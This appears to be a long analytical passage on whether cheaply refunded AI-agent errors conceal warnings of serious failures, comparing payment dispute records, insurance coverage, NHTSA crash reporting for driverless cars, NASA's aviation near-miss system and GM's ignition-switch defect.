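The loss came out of the bot's own funds. Finder attributes it to a misread instruction, an explanation too vague for another developer to test for, and doesn't describe a repair. The error became known because the bot had a public account on X. An agent that sent $40 to the wrong person from somebody's private account would not get the same attention.

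### Who pays, and what record is left

An ordinary customer whose AI agent makes a mistake may be able to get the money back in several ways. These differ in who bears the loss and how much anyone could later learn from the record.

| Route | Who usually bears the loss | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary refund | The seller | An entry in the seller's accounts, often without a cause |
| Card dispute | The merchant | A code for the customer's complaint |
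| Card company's protection against agent errors (planned) | Not yet clear | A claim that an agent made an error |
| No refund, under the terms of service | The customer | The customer's complaint, if there is one |
| Business insurance | The insurer, above the part the firm pays itself | A claims file, if the policy covers AI errors |

In the United States, a customer will often struggle to argue that an agent's purchase was unauthorised. Goodwin explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, a customer who gives an agent their login details has authorised its payments, even ones that go beyond the customer's instructions. The rules for credit cards arguably have a similar effect, but they also let customers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss.

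A card network's own rules can conflict. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of October 2026 make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. But Visa has not created a separate procedure for these disputes, so a customer can still complain that an item was not as described. No card rule makes the agent's developer pay. Under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. The developer could correct the fault in every copy of the agent, but it has no bill to pay and may never hear about the dispute.

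The merchant's record is little help in finding the cause. If an agent orders the wrong printer cartridge, the dispute may carry the code for "not as described", just as it would if the shop had sent the wrong one. TinyFish, a software vendor, notes that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a code for agents' errors, and that dispute files have no field for the instructions the customer gave the agent. Mastercard could count disputes over purchases by registered agents, because it issues those agents special card credentials, but it could not tell from the codes how many were the agent's fault.

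Merchants also have a reason to stop complaints from becoming formal disputes. Visa monitors merchants whose fraud reports and disputes exceed 1.5 per cent of their online sales and number at least 1,500 a month. Merchants can pay for a service that alerts them when a customer complains to the bank, so that they can refund the purchase before a chargeback goes on their record. Chargeflow claims that its alert service prevents up to 90 per cent of chargebacks. If that is right, 100 complaints about agents' mistakes could lead to as few as ten chargebacks, a reporting share of 0.1 before anyone tries to work out the cause.

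American Express says in *The next generation of commerce* (2026) that it will in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by "AI agent error", provided that the agent is registered and has sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted. To handle such a claim, somebody would have to compare what the customer wanted with what the agent bought. American Express could therefore end up with the first large set of purchase records sorted by whether an agent made a mistake, though it has not said that it would share them.

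Google has also developed a way to record what a customer approved. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the record doesn't help a customer whose agent buys something they didn't approve. It could still help an engineer, who needs to see both the instruction and the purchase to find the fault.

Customers who let agents trade for them usually have no right to a refund. Finder read the disclosures of five American platforms that offer trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the customer with the risk of a bad trade. The scheme that protects customers when a brokerage fails doesn't cover an agent's mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026) describes an agent that is told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it on an unauthorised bet. Nobody currently has to pay the customer back, so researchers from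 Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed a new system of financial protection.

Terms of service do not always determine who pays for an AI agent's mistake. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites lawyers who warn that a contract between a vendor and a business does not bind consumers, and that courts may look sceptically at disclaimers from a firm that controlled the agent. Since January 2026, a firm sued in California over an AI system it built, altered or used can no longer defend itself by blaming the system, though few customers will go to court over a $40 loss.

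These terms complicate the second premise of the argument for disclosure, that paying for small errors hides them. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, but the company owes nothing for a bad trade, so it has no financial reason to make that comparison for every loss. A duty to compensate customers might produce a better record of errors than the present rules do.

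### What insurers now cover

A business that has to pay for its AI's mistakes may have trouble claiming on its insurance. Roots (2026), a software company that follows the industry, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Heinrich once compared accidents across many employers while working at Travelers. An insurer that excludes AI-related damage will receive fewer claims about AI to compare.

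Other policies don't make clear whether they cover AI errors. A report by the insurance broker Lockton and the specialist insurer Armilla describes a customer-service chatbot that makes false promises about a warranty. Nobody has hacked the chatbot, so the loss may not count as a cyber claim, and it may not meet the conditions of a traditional liability policy either. If neither policy covers the loss, the business would pay its customers itself, and no insurer would have a full record of the error.

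Armilla and some others sell separate policies for AI. AI Productivity's *Insurers Draw Battle Lines on AI* says Armilla's policy covers up to $25 million per organisation, including losses from invented or inaccurate output. If enough firms bought such policies, the insurers could build a useful record of claims. For now, the risks of AI agents are "largely unpriced" and insurers often fail to notice them, according to a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI and described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help sell the new policies.

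### Why known cases cannot show how many are hidden

The famous cases here all became public for unusual reasons. The founder of PocketOS wrote a post that got more than 6.8 million views, an academic who studies welfare checked Deloitte's footnotes, and Lobstar Wilde had an audience on X. The award against Air Canada became news only because the airline and its customer failed to settle.

We can't tell from such cases how many others there were. Four public errors of some kind would suggest a total of about 400 if firms quietly deal with 99 out of every 100, but about 40,000 if they deal with 9,999 out of every 10,000. An increase in known cases could mean that AI systems are making more errors, that firms are refusing more refunds, or that journalists have become more interested.

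The known cases are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. They overrepresent errors that caused large losses, appeared in public documents or left customers feeling badly treated. If an AI buys the wrong item and the shop refunds it the same day, the error is unlikely to become a known case, even if it happens thousands of times a week.

Comparisons between firms have the same problem. Crane published his account after Railway had been unable to tell him for more than 30 hours whether it could recover his data. If Railway had restored the database in the first half hour, he might never have published the account. A hosting company that restores data quickly can therefore look safer than a slower rival, even if agents delete twice as many of its customers' databases.

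## Driverless cars: what minor crashes revealed and which must be reported

In the United States, a company whose driverless car dents a gate must usually report the crash to the federal government, even if it pays the gate's owner. The government publishes these reports, but nobody keeps a similar record of refunds for chatbot errors. Driverless cars are therefore a good way to check whether small AI errors warn of serious ones, and whether anyone uses the warning.

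### Uber's crashes before the death in Tempe

The reporting duty began in 2021, three years after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's automated driving system (ADS) hit her at 39 mph. An ADS is software that does all the driving within set conditions. Because Uber's was still under development, the company kept an operator behind the wheel to take over in emergencies.

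Uber's cars had been in many minor crashes by then. Its records listed 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months while its cars were driving themselves, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped test car. The test car hit something in the other two. In one, it struck a bent bollard that stuck out of the bicycle lane into its lane. In the other, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

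At least one manager thought the crashes were a warning. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes an email that Robbie Miller, who ran operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, reportedly sent to top managers days before Herzberg's death. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology, and that in February 2018 a car was "damaged nearly every other day".

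That would be about 14 damaged cars in one month, whereas 37 incidents in 18 months is about two a month. Miller may have included damage from when people were driving, which the NTSB's figure leaves out, or the company's records may have been incomplete. Anyone judging Uber's safety from its minor crashes would have reached very different conclusions from the two counts.

### Which of the 37 resembled the fatal crash

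To judge whether the earlier crashes were precursors, we need to know what went wrong in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed that crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
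| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

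Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the cars brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely, and by then it could not. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its ADS was engaged, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

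The operator was the final safeguard, but she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators had contributed.

Of the 37 earlier incidents, the bollard crash looks most like the one that killed Herzberg. In both, a test car failed to avoid something partly in its lane. But the NTSB doesn't give a cause for the bollard crash, so it fails the second step of the test for a precursor, which requires a cause precise enough to look for elsewhere. The software may have classified the bollard correctly but misjudged its width. The crash into the parked car has less in common with Herzberg's death, because the operator in that crash was watching the road and reacted.

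The 25 rear-end crashes may have a less obvious connection to the death. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason is likely to be hit from behind. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, investigated unexpected braking that led to rear-end crashes in another company's driverless cars, and that company, Zoox, later issued a recall. The NTSB does not say that Uber's rear-end crashes had this cause, or that they were the reason for the one-second delay. But a company that wanted fewer such crashes could easily have chosen to make its cars slower to brake, and a drop in minor crashes would then have been a sign of greater danger to pedestrians.

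The best precursors to Herzberg's death were failures that caused no crash. Uber's test fleet had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and its software had presumably lost track of other people in the same way, without consequences because they were not in front of the car. The operator's inattention was also visible beforehand. On the night of the crash she spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down. About 23 minutes before the collision, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 40 mph to cover about 470 metres. A camera facing her recorded all of it, yet she had never received a reprimand.

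Those 26.5 seconds easily meet the test for a precursor. The hazard was a heavy car at speed, the cause was an operator who had stopped watching software that couldn't brake properly in an emergency, and the only missing circumstance was a pedestrian in the road. Nobody had suffered a loss, so no payment hid this evidence. Uber had it on video and needed to review the footage.

In his email, Miller blamed the operators and the technology, both of which later failed in Tempe. His warning was right but too broad for an engineer to know what to fix, and he sent it only days before the crash.

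### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a clearer pattern of minor crashes. Its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. This comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the form that American law requires when a manufacturer recalls a product.

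NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's driverless cars on 13 May 2024. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which announced the inquiry, cites 22 incidents, including 17 crashes that Waymo had reported under the federal reporting order. NHTSA learned of the other five from public sources, because the order covers only crashes. These included cars driving on the wrong side of the road or into construction zones.

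Ten days later NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the inquiry began. Over the following months it gave NHTSA information on nine more such collisions. It released improved software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. On 1 May 2025 its safety board decided to recall the old software, which was no longer in use, to meet its legal reporting obligations. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles and required no further action.

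The nine additional collisions happened between February and December 2024, so at least some took place after NHTSA wrote its letter. The figures therefore don't show that NHTSA had known about only seven of the 16. As far as the documents show, the regulator could see the pattern about as well as the company could.

Neither the recall report nor the document opening the inquiry mentions anyone paying for the damage. Waymo or its insurer probably paid, as a business normally would when its car hits someone's gate.

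A company must report a crash to NHTSA whether or not it has compensated anyone, so payment would not have hidden the collisions.

The recall made public a repair that could otherwise have gone unannounced, but it left out the specific cause, which would have been the most useful part. Waymo wrote that the collisions happened because of how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, which covers nearly every way a driverless car can hit something. The form has a separate space for the cause, and the entry there is "NR", for "not reported". Another developer could learn from the recall that it should test its cars on gates and chains, but it couldn't learn what to look for in its own software.

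The fault could still have been dangerous even though none of the 16 collisions injured anyone. If one gate collision in six caused an injury, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no injuries in 16 collisions. The danger would also depend on the type of barrier. A car that fails to stop for a chain across a car park does little damage, but if the same fault affected barriers at railway crossings, it could kill everyone in the car.

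The inquiry grew to cover much more than gates. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives a final total of 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, and says NHTSA closed the case without further action. This does not show that reporting made Waymo repair its software any sooner, since the company says the work was already under way.

### Avride's lane changes

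Avride is a smaller company whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app, with an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 Avride crashes, one of which had allegedly caused a minor injury. The company's own crash reports prompted the inquiry, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). NHTSA staff watched video of every crash and saw the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

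The lane changes pass the test for a precursor even if all 16 crashes were slow, because a car that moves into an occupied lane at 14 mph could do the same at 60. The individual crashes sound trivial. In December 2025, an Avride car travelling at 14 mph hit the open door of a parked pickup truck, according to a report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Avride replied that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. The Autopian's *this autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers* guessed that many were bumper taps and suggested that Avride might just be reporting diligently.

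Avride issued a recall in August because its software could steer a car towards a vehicle in the next lane with too little warning for the operator to react (Avride, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026). Between January and March, the company had already released three updates that fixed the fault. It finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before the inquiry opened, but its safety team did not identify the fault as a safety problem requiring a report until 13 August.

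Avride had apparently repaired the fault without putting all its evidence together. NHTSA's request for more information in June led it to examine the crashes together, alongside its records of near misses and ADS disengagements. General Motors' airbag specialist similarly began tracking crashes after NHTSA asked about them. Avride was also installing a further update that warns operators of a likely collision.

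The recall addresses only part of what NHTSA saw. It covers sideways movements into other vehicles but doesn't mention failing to slow for traffic ahead, and it may not cover the pickup's open door. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Avride says NHTSA cited 21, while NHTSA's document lists 18 reports on 16 crashes, including three versions of the report on one crash.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

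In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

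*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) is an email that NHTSA sent to Waymo on 24 November about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In it, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had put a suitable software fix in place. Waymo later told NHTSA that it had finished installing one a week before the email.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, describes the fault as cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus setting off again while its lights were still flashing. But the school district's spokesperson, quoted in Education Week (2026), said violations continued after the recall. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, all recorded by cameras on its buses.

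In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also notes that the total number of incidents isn't public.

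The fix did not end the violations, but without knowing their total number or the miles driven, we can't tell how far it failed. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 40 buses in 50 million miles before the fix and 60 in 150 million miles afterwards. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, even though the rate had halved. People may also have become more likely to report violations once the problem was well known.

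A Waymo car can pass a school bus without hitting anything, so the crash-reporting order does not cover these near misses. The evidence came from video and from cameras that a school district had installed on its own buses. Outsiders with independent records can check a company's claim that it has fixed a fault. For the gates and chains, the public has only Waymo's claim that the update made collisions much less likely.

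### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 applies to 106 named companies that make or operate vehicles with an ADS or with advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the order's current requirements, which date from an April 2025 amendment. The order covers a crash if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The rules for vehicles with an ADS are as follows.

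1. The company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user.
2. The company must report any other crash with property damage by the fifteenth of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, **or** the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, **or** the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle or object.

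For vehicles with driver assistance, where a human is still driving, companies have to report only the more serious crashes. They don't have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed.

Before the amendment, companies had to report every ADS crash, however small. NHTSA says it added the new conditions largely to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS car. The amendment also ended duplicate reports by several companies on the same crash, and monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report.

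Under the order, a company counts as knowing about a crash once it receives information from any source, including "claims, demands, and lawsuits". It must report an alleged crash even before checking that it happened. So a company that pays a gate's owner $500 on the same day still has to report the collision, and the owner's demand for money may trigger that duty. The duty removes the link between compensation and concealment that the second premise of the argument for disclosure relies on. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with personal details and some business information removed, so other firms and the public can read them.

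Under NHTSA's notice, a company must report a minor crash if the damage exceeds $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), from the body that represents state licensing officials, incorrectly treats a minor crash as reportable only if it meets both conditions.

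The table shows what difference this makes for crashes with no injuries, tows or airbags.

| Crash | NHTSA's rule | AAMVA's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An ADS car breaks a $300 chain | Report | No report |
| An ADS car does $600 of damage to a parked van | Report | No report |
| Another driver does $4,000 of damage to a stationary ADS car | Report | No report |
| Another driver does $400 of damage to a stationary ADS car | No report | No report |
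| An ADS car wrecks a $5,000 gate | Report | Report |

Under the rule, a company can leave a minor crash unreported only if the damage is small, another vehicle was involved, and the ADS vehicle was not the one that struck the other.

### The dispute over fender-benders and near misses

NHTSA asked for public comments on the order in March 2026 and answered them in May. It wrote that it had reviewed thousands of reports and believes "fender bender" crashes with minor damage are less likely to give it something to act on. Receiving fewer reports of these crashes would leave its staff more time for serious ones. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because doing so would add to companies' work.

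AAMVA argues that the data is valuable for the patterns it reveals. It says repeated minor failures on one type of road or in one set of conditions can be "precisely the leading indicators of systemic defects". It adds that an automated driving system that fails to avoid another driver's mistake may also have a defect.

AAMVA misreads the rule, which weakens its case. Most of the low-speed failures it fears will go unreported, such as a driverless car failing to detect an object and hitting it, must still be reported whatever the damage. Its argument is stronger for crashes in which another vehicle hits the driverless car. Such crashes revealed Zoox's braking problem, although three of them involved injuries. If the same defect caused only scratched bumpers, the crashes could now go unreported.

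Neither side offers much evidence. AAMVA cites no defect that minor crashes revealed. NHTSA doesn't say how many fender-bender reports it studied or how many informed an investigation, and its test of usefulness is partly circular. It kept the kinds of report that had most often informed its investigations, but if its staff assumed that fender-benders were trivial, they would rarely have investigated them.

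NHTSA objects to requiring reports of near misses because of the cost, but it doesn't estimate that cost. It could be high if every sudden stop counted as a near miss. But Waymo's school-bus violations and the inattention of Uber's operator were near misses, and they were better warnings than most of the crashes.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning tool and isn't meant for comparing companies, and that investigators can ask for mileage later. That is reasonable for finding a defect in one company's software, but nobody can tell from the reports alone whether Avride's 16 crashes were many or few for the distance its cars had driven.

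### The present rule applied to earlier cases

If the current order had been in force when Uber was testing its cars, it would have covered some of the 37 incidents but not the best warnings.

| Event | Would a company have to report it now? |
|---|---|
| Uber: 33 crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car | Only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000, or the crash met one of the five-day conditions |
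| Uber: the bollard | Yes, at any level of damage |
| Uber: the parked car | Yes, because the test car did the striking and the ADS had been engaged seconds earlier |
| Uber: two cases of vandalism | Probably not, though the order defines "crash" broadly |
| Uber: an operator who looked away, and software that lost track of people | No |
| Waymo: 16 collisions with gates and chains | Yes, if there was any damage at all |
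| Waymo: passing stopped school buses | No |

Uber's cars had radars at the back and along the sides, so a knock from another vehicle could easily have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and many of the 33 crashes would probably have been reportable. The bollard crash, which most resembled Herzberg's death, would have been reportable regardless. A regulator who read the report might have asked why the car had failed to avoid an object partly in its lane, and might then have discovered the tracking fault, though a single damaged bollard may well not have prompted that much investigation.

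The order requires Waymo to report even the cheapest collisions with gates and chains, because these are not vehicles, so the reporting share is close to 1. Under AAMVA's reading, a company would never have to report a broken $300 chain, and the same pattern could take much longer to appear.

After the 2025 amendment narrowed the reporting rule, Avride filed the reports that led to the inquiry into the company. The rule therefore still covers enough minor crashes to show a pattern at a company with only about 200 cars.

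### What the reports cost

NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, one by an engineer and 20 minutes each by an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, which would take companies 19,208 hours and cost them about $2.4 million. It estimated 31,319 hours for the previous version of the order. Some of the reduction comes from dropping duplicate and empty reports, so the reduction doesn't measure how much work the minor crashes caused.

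The monthly reports, which cover the minor ADS crashes, make up 2,615 of the total and cost about $660,000 a year. They would roughly pay for themselves if they prevented one serious $10 million failure every 15 years, not counting the time NHTSA's staff spend reading them. That seems a modest requirement for a technology that drives millions of miles a week, though no one has shown that the reports prevent failures that often.

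Each report costs companies about $253, almost as much as a $300 chain. A report that took as long to write about a $40 refund would cost six times the refund. Driverless cars also record their own crashes in detail, which makes the crashes unusually easy to report.

The reporting rules may change again. In May, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting requirement for another three years and said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, though it does not appear to have published a proposal yet. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes separate work on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road. Any further change to the reporting conditions would make trends harder to follow, which NHTSA gave as one reason for keeping the 30-second rule. The $1,000 condition has already made trends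 harder to follow by removing some crashes from the count.

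## Whether organisations act on the near misses they record

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, but according to NASA (2021), the company had no way to warn other airlines.

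The third premise of the argument for disclosure is that some people would act on such warnings if they could see them. United's near miss can't test this, because nobody at TWA saw the warning. Organisations that had many warnings on file before a disaster provide a better test.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened its own programme to collect reports of near misses, but after six months it had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots who admitted mistakes would have been giving it evidence against themselves. In April 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA pays for and NASA runs.

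NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes what happens to a report.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else working in aviation tells NASA about an unsafe event. Nobody has to report.
2. Specialists read the report for hazards and alert people who could deal with anything critical.
3. They combine reports of the same event, remove the names of people and companies, and label the event so that others can search for it.
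4. NASA publishes reports in a database that goes back to 1988. It also uses them in newsletters, studies and monthly calls with the industry.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to punish anyone. Reporting can also spare a pilot a penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions, including that the pilot sent the report within 10 days and had not been found breaking a rule in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes, whereas a firm that has just refunded a customer has no such reason to tell a regulator.

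NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 1.4 million reports and issued more than 6,000 alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports, without ever revealing who reported. Those figures are good evidence that people trust the system and that somebody reads the reports, but they don't show how many recipients of an alert changed anything, or how many accidents the changes prevented. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing runway sign but can't order it to replace the sign. American flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warning equipment have also improved, so the accident rate alone doesn't show how much ASRS contributed.

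The number of reports doesn't reliably show whether organisations act on them either. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that the reports are not a valid statistical sample, though people often treat them as one.

### Why a near miss can make people feel safer

A near miss shows that something went wrong, but people may pay more attention to the fact that it ended well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer after them, even when the calculated risk has not changed.

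Dillon and Tinsley's experiments included a game in which players ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, with estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged. In the second experiment, everyone saw data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option because the risk felt smaller to them.

Feeling safer after surviving a risk is sometimes reasonable. Suppose you think it equally likely that a storm destroys a rover one time in ten or one time in two. The chance of losing the rover in its first storm is then 30 per cent. If it survives three storms, the lower figure becomes much more likely, and the chance of losing it in the fourth falls to about 16 per cent. But this reasoning works only if survival is all you learn. If the rover survives the third storm with a cracked wheel, you have also learned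 that storms can crack wheels, and you should probably worry more.

How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that near misses can make people more or less cautious. A family whose house escapes a hurricane may prepare less for the next one if they see the escape as a disaster that didn't happen, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost did. Managers can influence how people interpret these events. In a study of NASA described in ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, people recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and stressed the importance of the project.

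### Which near misses airlines learn from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, looked for the same effect in real airlines. They used regression on American data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses where the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious harm.

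Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives Madsen's explanation that an airline learns from a near miss if it belongs to a recognised category that people know has caused accidents before. Airlines may also have had less to learn from the less alarming events, but some of those events clearly mattered. In March 2000 a Southwest jet landed too fast at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Its pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Earlier landings of that kind had looked like successes because the approach had worked.

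Even an accurate count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Over one month, monitoring equipment at four airports recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. It happened 21 times in 253,360 encounters at Atlanta and five times in 16,433 at Memphis, and no aircraft collided on the taxiways at any of the four. Memphis's rate was nearly four times Atlanta's, which could mean that the airport was more dangerous or that its pilots and controllers were good at working with little space. Georgetown University's article gives Atlanta's rate as 31 per cent higher than Minneapolis's, but by its own counts the rate was about 11 per cent lower.

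### Whether a cheap refund looks like proof that the system copes

These studies did not test refunds, but an error that a firm settles cheaply is much like the near misses that airlines ignored. Staff at an online shop recognise a wrong charge as a problem, but they don't know of any disaster that such a problem has led to. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen write in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that the small failures of daily business, which people rarely mention, are the more common and more harmful kind of near miss.

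A refund can even look like good news. The customer complained, an agent paid $40, the customer went away satisfied, and the complaints team met its target. GM's engineers similarly treated stalling cars as an inconvenience to the driver.

On the other hand, refunds cost money, so a manager may well ask about a rising total. But the manager is likely to ask how to reduce the bill, and could do that by refusing more claims or slowing the refund process.

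A long run of cheap errors is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a billing agent makes the same mistake 1,000 times and a refund settles it every time. If three in every 1,000 such mistakes were serious, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. So the firm can be fairly confident only that the serious share, *q* in the earlier formula, is below about 0.003. If the agent goes on to make the mistake 100,000 times, up to about 300 of those mistakes could be serious.

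The refunds show that the firm can deal with wrong charges, but they are no evidence that it could deal with an error that money can't fix.

### What the vehicle regulator did with its reports

NHTSA received reports related to GM's faulty ignition switch more than a decade before the 2014 recall. GM's confidential settlements had not kept those reports from the regulator. In *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (2015), Calvin Scovel, then inspector general of the Department of Transportation, told the Senate why NHTSA missed the defect. His auditors had examined the agency's defects office.

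Between January 2003 and February 2014, the office received 9,266 complaints about the cars that GM eventually recalled. Besides its reports of deaths and injuries, GM sent about 15,600 field reports, which describe faults in individual cars. Many of these must have concerned other problems, so somebody had to pick out the ones that described the same fault.

The filing system made that very difficult, because reports of keys being knocked out of position could land in different categories and look unrelated to anyone counting by category. Carmakers had to assign each report to one of 24 categories, although a typical car has more than 15,000 components. GM filed one report of a key that could easily be knocked out of position under "Engine and Engine Cooling", and another, about a driver whose knee had hit the key ring, under "Electrical". When a Saturn owner complained in 2003 that the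 engine cut out whenever a knee touched the keys, NHTSA's own contractors recorded the complaint as a problem with the headlight switch.

NHTSA staff told the auditors that some carmakers also wrote "strange odor" in field reports instead of mentioning fire, to keep the reports out of the fire category.

The office had too few people reading complaints, and they had too little time. In 2014 it received about 330 complaints a day, and one employee decided which deserved a closer look. He spent about half his day on other work, which left at most 44 seconds for each complaint. He passed about a tenth of them to eight screeners senior to him. In the months before the recall, he passed on only 27 of 926 complaints about the GM cars, or 3 per cent. Eleven of the 27 mentioned front airbags that had not inflated, and the senior screeners dismissed those as showing no trend or little danger. Three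 of the screeners who worked on airbags had no training in them.

Even so, a screener noticed that something was wrong with the airbags, and in November 2007 a panel considered whether to investigate. NHTSA's head of enforcement thought the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on", but he wasn't at the meeting. Panel members wrongly believed that the airbags had stayed folded because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag specialist added that the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion had about as many complaints of this kind as similar cars.

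That comparison mixed unlike events. Airbags are supposed not to inflate in many crashes, depending on the car's speed and where it is hit. A total that includes those crashes can look normal even if a faulty switch stopped the airbags from inflating in some of the others.

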